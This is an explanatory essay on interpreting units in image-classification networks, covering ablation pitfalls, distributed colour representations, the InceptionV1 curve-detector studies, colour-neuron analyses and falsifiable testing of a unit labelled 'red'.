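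Training affects how redundant a network's units are. Morcos and colleagues explain that a network could cope with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, by copying the same information to several units. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with half of the fifth layer's units switched off at random, removing any one unit from that layer afterwards did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The layer also had far fewer units that matched labels. In a network trained with dropout, a small effect from removing a single red unit is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores red.

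### When the damage is misleading

Ablating a unit can also damage the network even when the unit carries no useful information. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every image, and a later unit computes ReLU(s + u − 5), where u is the constant unit's activation and s is a useful signal between 0 and 4. Normally the two fives cancel and the later unit outputs s. If we set u to zero, the later unit computes ReLU(s − 5), which is zero for every image, so the useful signal is lost.

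Replacing u with its mean would do no damage in this case, but for a unit that is usually inactive, zero is more natural. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a value it is very unlikely to produce would probably reduce performance drastically. It is therefore worth plotting the unit's activations before choosing a replacement value, and repeating the experiment with a second value.

Values that are typical for each unit can still form an unnatural combination. If red and pink units are always active together, the later layers have never received input in which only the pink unit is active. This kind of disruption should affect many classes, so damage confined to classes in which red matters is stronger evidence that the network uses the red unit's response.

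### Colours spread over many units

A network may also represent red as a pattern across many units, none of which would get the label "red". In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested how much better a combination of units matches a concept than the best single unit does. For each of 682 concepts in Broden, they thresholded the activations of every unit in a layer of AlexNet, learned a weight for each unit, and used the weighted sum to predict which pixels showed the concept. They then computed the IoU on separate images.

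Combining units worked at least as well as using the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. For colours, it worked up to four times as well. In the fifth layer, which has 256 units, combinations performed best with 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects, and 128 for colours.

Colour seems to be spread especially widely across units, but part of this effect may come from the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi used the same threshold as Network Dissection, which makes each unit active on only 0.5% of positions and so keeps its IoU low for any common colour. A combination of 128 units avoids this limit because it could be active on up to 64% of positions. Repeating the comparison with a lower activation threshold for single units would show how much of the combination's fourfold advantage remains.

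Fong and Vedaldi also found that many concepts share the same best unit. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, one first-layer unit is the best match for "red", with an IoU of 0.098, and for 43 other concepts. Several of these, such as taillights and telephone booths, are often red, so the unit may simply respond to a reddish colour. For others, such as henhouses, the unit's IoU rounds to zero, and it is the best match only because every other unit matches just as poorly.

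De Vries and colleagues found signs of colour categories in the combined output of a whole layer. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with a new classifier, and trained only this classifier to classify the colours of words drawn in a few narrow bands of hue. They then tested it on all other hues. When they shifted the training bands around the hue circle, the borders between the classes it assigned mostly stayed in place, dividing the circle into about seven categories. Similar borders appeared when they varied the luminance of the images, so brightness alone doesn't explain them.

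The same architecture did not develop such human-like categories when trained on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories help with recognising objects. That is plausible, but a new classifier can only show that information about colour is available. Neither this study nor Net2Vec removed the colour information to see whether the network became worse at its original task.

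To remove red from a layer's output, one can treat the weighted combination for red as a direction and subtract the output's component along it. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (5, 0), and the direction for red is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of red is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which contains no red. But the second unit now has an activation of −2.4, which is impossible after ReLU, so any drop in the network's performance could come from this unnatural value rather than from the loss of red. Subtracting vectors of the same size in random directions would be a useful control.

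### Measuring contributions

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) starts from each unit's effect on the output instead of its activation. In the simplest version, a unit's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that activation. In the example with tomatoes and limes, the red unit has an activation of 0.8 and a gradient of 2, so it contributes 1.6 to the tomato score. A strongly active unit can contribute zero, or a negative amount if it lowers the score.

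Their main method averages the gradient over ten steps as the input to the calculation rises from a baseline to its actual level. They calculated how much ResNet-50's units contributed to the network's top class score for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A sparse autoencoder then grouped units that tend to contribute together into what they call modes.

They tested the modes by ablation. For each class, they found the mode that best matched it and removed the units with the largest weights in that mode. For black widow spiders, they used the two best modes, and removing 2% of the units greatly reduced accuracy on the spiders while hardly affecting other classes. Across classes, lowering accuracy this way required removing fewer units than when they chose the units from modes based on activations. Keeping only the selected units also preserved accuracy on the target class better. So contributions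 are a better guide than activations to which units a network uses for a class.

A unit's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two units' values, a = 5 and b = 4. If both values rise from zero in proportion, a is always larger, so a gets a contribution of 5 and b gets zero. But removing a lowers the output only from 5 to 4, because b is then the larger value. Redundant units therefore need an ablation test even when their contributions are known.

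The ResNet-50 experiments cover object classes and broader groups of classes, but the method could also help with colour. One could compare how much a unit that responds to red contributes to the "tomato" output on images of red tomatoes and on copies recoloured blue. If the contribution is large only for the red tomatoes, the unit is a good candidate for ablation.

### Evidence for a class and evidence against it

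A network can also use red to rule something out. According to Paper Notes' summary, *Feature Segregation by Signed Weights in Artificial Vision Systems and Biological Models* (ICLR 2026) describes experiments that removed either the positive or the negative weights leading to a network's output units. The researchers then generated images that activated each output unit as strongly as possible. Removing the positive weights made the objects in these images unrecognisable, while removing the negative weights left the objects and mainly changed the background and colours. The researchers conclude that positive weights carry information about objects and negative weights about context.

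Part of this difference may arise because activations can't be negative after ReLU. An output unit with only negative weights therefore reaches its maximum when all its inputs are zero, so maximizing it doesn't require drawing an object. This would also fit the finding that the difference disappeared in networks using the tanh function, which allows negative activations. The content of the generated images is still informative, but how strongly each kind of weight affects them is weak evidence of how much the network relies on that kind when classifying photographs.

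Ablating a red unit can reduce accuracy on tomatoes even if the unit has no effect on the tomato score. Suppose the unit lowers the lime score by 2 on red images. Without it, the lime score rises on every red image, and the network may start calling tomatoes limes. Accuracy on tomatoes would also fall if the unit supported "tomato" directly. Recording the scores of both classes before and after the ablation would distinguish the two cases.

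## Two claims tested by several methods: curves and colours

A unit's label can pass one kind of test and fail another, so the best evidence comes from testing the same units in many ways. Researchers have done this for ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 and, more recently, for five colour units in three other networks.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Running many tests doesn't help if none of them could have counted against the label. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that people who study neural networks rely too much on striking pictures and on the intuitions these suggest. They want claims that an experiment could show to be false, and they illustrate this by improving one claim in steps:

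1. Selective units are the foundation of how a network works. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here.
2. If selectivity matters, the network should contain selective units. This could be false but rarely will be, since even a first-layer kernel with random weights usually prefers some hue.
3. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective units should lower accuracy.
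4. Removing units that are selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the more selective the unit, the larger the drop. If the network relies on combinations of units instead, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single units.

The last version predicts which images the removal will affect and how strongly, and it includes a prediction from the rival explanation. For colour, it would predict that removing a strongly red-selective unit harms performance on images of tomatoes more than removing a weakly red-selective unit with weights of similar size.

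According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), research on causes and mechanisms seems to come closer to this standard, but its claims are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A properly falsifiable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and a clear line between success and failure.

### Ten curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and borders with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds to curves at a different orientation. The researchers expected to study the family for a week but worked on it for months, and most of their manual work was on unit 3b:379.

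Curves were a good choice for settling the argument over what networks detect. Nearly everyone accepts that networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubt that they contain detectors for things like faces. Curves fall in between, and they are easy to draw.

The group's response claim is that curves themselves raise the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany them. Their coverage claim is that the units respond to many kinds of curve and have no important second function. They also claim that the family as a whole covers every orientation.

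#### Optimised pictures and clocks

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the program was set to favour differences between the pictures. The unit is therefore unlikely to respond about equally to two unrelated things, but this test doesn't rule out weaker responses to other things.

An optimised picture can also be unlike anything that normally activates the unit. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit that responds to random static, whose optimal picture may be a plain grey square. Pixel values in static scatter around grey, so grey is the most probable value for each pixel, but real static is almost never a plain grey square.

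The photographs that most activated 3b:379 contained curves at the expected orientation, but many showed clocks. To find out what in each photograph mattered, the researchers multiplied the activation of every unit in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379. These products approximately add up to the unit's activation before ReLU, so they show which inputs were responsible. The researchers then generated a picture of what those inputs respond to, and it showed the curves in the photograph. This is evidence that the unit was not responding to clocks as such, although it would be hard to rule that out completely using only photographs of clocks.

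#### Activations at every strength

None of this covers ordinary activations, so the researchers also looked at activations across the whole dataset. Before ReLU, the activations of 3b:379 average about −200. About 11% are above zero, and activations become exponentially rarer as they increase.

One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of 100 on the activation scale, because a random sample would have contained hardly any strong activations. He sorted the images into curves at roughly the right orientation, curves more than 45° off, imperfect curves, and images with no curve.

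The four groups separated clearly by activation. Strong activations came from good curves, while weak ones often came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. The most negative values before ReLU came from curves facing another way. These results are much better evidence than a set of top images, because they could have revealed a second kind of stimulus that produces moderate activations.

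The results for coverage are less clear-cut. The unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. The group did not publish a precision–recall curve because they thought labelling errors among the huge number of weak cases would dominate recall. Instead, they weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's mean activation, which is the level multiplied by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 in one case out of 1,000 contributes 0.5, and so does an activation of 50 in one case out of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activation.

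The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. When they looked at the contributions from the previous layer, they found faint curves in many supposedly unrelated images. They may well be right, since the labeller had started to see afterimages of curves after looking at hundreds of them. But if every disagreement between the person and the unit counts as the person's mistake, no photograph could show that the unit's label is wrong.

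In a fairer check, several people who don't know the proposed label would describe the disputed images, mixed with similar images that don't activate the unit. If they mentioned curves equally often for both sets, "curve" wouldn't explain the remaining 45%.

#### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Rotating a photograph changes the direction of its curves but not its colours. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the units, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the next unit in the family rose. A unit that responded to a colour, or to clocks at any angle, wouldn't behave like this.

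They also drew curves from scratch, varying their orientation and curvature. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on the dataset. The drawings had no numerals or hands, so the unit does not need a clock to respond. By contrast, Fu's bars hardly activated the deep units of AlexNet.

Straight edges at the right orientation partly activated the units, so they might respond to any shape with that orientation. The researchers tested this with angles made of two straight lines, then with shapes that gradually turned the angle into an arc. Angles activated the units most when they most resembled the preferred curve, and activation rose as the corner became rounder. The researchers couldn't test every possible shape, but angles were a sensible place to look for evidence against the claim that the units detect curves.

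Further drawings confirmed that the specific colours mattered little, although the units do respond slightly more when the two sides of a curve differ in colour. A red unit's response should instead change a lot with hue and little with shape.

Changes in orientation or curvature that people can barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve at this orientation" predicts the overall pattern of responses but not these jumps.

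#### Weights and a handmade replacement

The tests with images don't show how the unit detects curves. Its main inputs are simpler curve and line units in the previous layer, each connected to it by a 5-by-5 grid of weights. If an earlier unit has a similar orientation to the curve unit, the positive weights in its grid form an arc, so the curve unit adds up responses to short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. If the earlier unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

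A unit's weights can reveal causes of its activation that a set of images might miss, because a second kind of stimulus would have to reach the unit through some of those weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a stimulus, but they couldn't explain what many of the smaller weights do, and they accept that a rare second stimulus may exist. Small weights can have a large combined effect. If 200 inputs each have a weight of 0.01 and an activation of 5, they contribute 200 × 0.01 × 5 = 10, as much as one input with a weight of 1 and an activation of 10.

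In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built curve detectors by hand, setting the weights according to their account of how the trained units work. The handmade units' activations approximated those of the trained units on synthetic curves across a range of orientations and radii. The handmade version has around 50,000 weights and handles varied colours and textures less well than the original.

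This prediction was risky, because a wrong account could easily have produced units that didn't detect curves. Its success shows that the proposed method is sufficient for detecting drawn curves, but the handmade units' weaker performance on colours and textures suggests that the trained units do something more. A good further test would be to replace the original units in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and measure the network's accuracy.

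The evidence for the use claim is weaker. Curve detectors feed into next-layer units that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, but the weights between the layers can't show how much the network's classifications depend on the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit (a set of units and the weights between them) should be able to predict what happens when those weights change. In Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version, the researcher likewise predicts the loss of accuracy on round objects when the curve units are removed.

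The group did give up one label, which is some reassurance that they were willing to let evidence count against their labels. Unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers now regard it as a detector of tilted circles.

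### Curves that no single unit covers

The claim that the ten units cover every orientation has held up least well. The group's own plot of the units' responses had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The group suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations in combinations of units, using sparse autoencoders. These approximate a layer's activations x at one position as

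x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is constant, each d is a fixed combination of units, and each f is a number for how strongly that feature is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero. In layer 3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as units.

Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations those detectors don't cover. Combining units by subtraction can detect something that no single unit detects. Suppose a double-curve unit outputs 5 for curves facing left or right, and another unit outputs 5 only for curves facing right. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first's leaves 5 for curves facing left and zero for curves facing right.

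Gorton found a real example in unit 359 of the same layer, which the earlier group had described as a double-curve unit. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was the autoencoder's error, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. As the penalty grew, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened, which supports the suspicion.

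Gorton calls this a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The researcher also chooses the length of the feature list, and a longer list could divide a continuous range of orientations more finely. Finding a feature at a new orientation is therefore weak evidence that the network has a separate detector for it. It is better evidence that the layer carries information about curves at that orientation, spread over several units. To find out whether later layers use that information, someone would have to remove those combinations of unit activations and measure the effect.

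The first autoencoder for layer 3b covered only the branch with 5-by-5 kernels, where most of the known curve detectors are. When Gorton later trained one on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had about 20% of its positive weights on units outside it.

Even perfect descriptions of all ten units would therefore leave out some of the curves that the layer represents, but this does not make 3b:379 a worse detector of its own kind of curve.

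### Five colour units

*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* takes a similar approach to colour. Its three criteria for accepting an interpretation of a unit are completeness, falsifiability and relevance. Earlier studies of colour units had become more sophisticated, but none had tested the same unit against several explicit standards at once.

Completeness presumably corresponds to the coverage claim, and relevance to the use claim. Falsifiability applies to the interpretation rather than the unit. "This unit is involved in colour processing" would fail because almost any result is compatible with it. "Red raises this unit's activation more than any other hue does" could pass, because a single hue sweep might refute it.

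The protocol has four parts:

- Synthetic stimuli separate a colour from the objects that usually have it.
- Categorising natural images checks whether the interpretation also works on photographs.
- Interventions on the input change the image while the network stays the same.
- Ablation changes the unit while the image stays the same.

The study identifies five units in ResNet50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 that meet all three criteria. Some are excitatory, meaning that certain colours raise their activation. Others are inhibitory, meaning that certain colours lower it, or bimodal, meaning that they have two preferred ranges of colour.

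The inhibitory units are the most interesting because top-activating images could easily miss them. One unit in Engilberge and colleagues' sweep, for example, responded to almost every hue except one. If a unit outputs 0.5 for green and 3 for grey and every other hue, one can test the label "green lowers the activation" by recolouring images. Recolouring green leaves brown should raise the activation towards 3, and recolouring a brown chair green should lower it. If neither happens, the label is wrong.

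Only ResNet50 is a convolutional network. The other two, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32, are vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and exchange information between all of them. Units in their later layers aren't the outputs of kernels that slide over an image. If each network contributed at least one of the five units, only one to three units provide direct evidence about convolutional kernels.

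By Leavitt and Morcos's standard, the colour study improves on the curve study because it makes ablation part of the protocol and states its criteria explicitly. The cut-offs determine how demanding those criteria are. Passing is impressive if an interpretation has to account for 90% of a unit's activation on photographs. On the hand-labelled images, the curve label would fail that requirement but would pass one of 50%. Researchers also need to set the cut-offs before selecting the units, since it is easy to find a standard that five known units happen to meet.

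Ablation results also need to be compared with a prediction, for example that removing a red unit will lower accuracy more on tomatoes and fire engines than on blue copies of them.

### From a few units to the rest

Well-chosen examples can show that understandable units exist, but not how common they are. If five units drawn at random all passed, we could be 95% confident that more than about 55% of the network's units would pass, because 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05. This calculation doesn't apply to units that researchers selected because they looked promising. Three units are also only about 0.01% of the more than 26,000 in ResNet50, counting every convolutional layer.

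Passing the tests is also weaker evidence when there are many candidates. Suppose that each of four tests wrongly passes an unsuitable unit 10% of the time, and that the errors are independent. An unsuitable unit then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all four, so we should expect two or three out of 26,000 such units to pass by luck. Psychologists faced a similar problem and responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple comparisons, and preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research can now start to develop its own safeguards. For colour units, it would help if researchers reported how many candidates they screened.

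Units that respond very clearly to something may also be unusual or unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known unit in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When a later study removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a similar result for units that seem to respond to the number of objects in an image. After pruning the networks to keep the units most relevant to behaviour, the researchers found that the number detectors weren't critical to how the units collectively represent number. Both results concern the use claim, so the units may still respond as their labels suggest.

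InceptionV1 contains units that are much harder to label than the curve detectors. Unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues see no hidden feature that these have in common. They consider such units a major obstacle to their approach. They also report curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. If it holds up, what we learn about curve detectors in one network would apply to those in others, but we would learn little from it about the other units in the same layer.

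Studies of many units have the opposite weakness. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues use can score labels across whole layers of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, two of the architectures in the colour study, even where the units have no known correct label. But it is only one test, and it provides little information about coverage. A sensible compromise would be to draw 100 units at random from one network and run the full protocol on all of them. Even if only 20 passed, the result would be more informative about units in general than five more successes.

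### Results that would refute "red"

The table shows how the tests apply to a unit labelled "red". A bad result refutes the claim in the middle column, but the other claims may still be true.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating images | Coverage, at the highest activations only | Many of the images contain no red |
| Random images from every activation level, labelled blind | Coverage | Much of the unit's total activation comes from images without red |
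| Dataset with a colour label for every pixel | Response | Red pixels are no more likely to be active than other pixels |
| Hue sweep at several brightness levels | Response to red in particular | The peak moves to another hue when brightness changes, or grey activates the unit just as strongly |
| Recoloured copies of the same object | Response to the colour rather than the object | A blue strawberry activates the unit as strongly as a red one |
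| Red on many different objects | Response to red in general | Red strawberries activate the unit, but red cars and umbrellas don't |
| Handmade replacement | The account of how the unit detects red | The replacement's activations differ widely from the unit's on new images |
| Ablation, on red images and recoloured copies | Use | Class scores stay the same, or change equally on both sets of images |
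| Removal of a combination of units that represents red | That the network relies mainly on this one unit for red | Removing the combination does far more damage than removing the unit |
| The same tests on an untrained copy of the network | That training produced the selectivity | Untrained units are just as selective for red |
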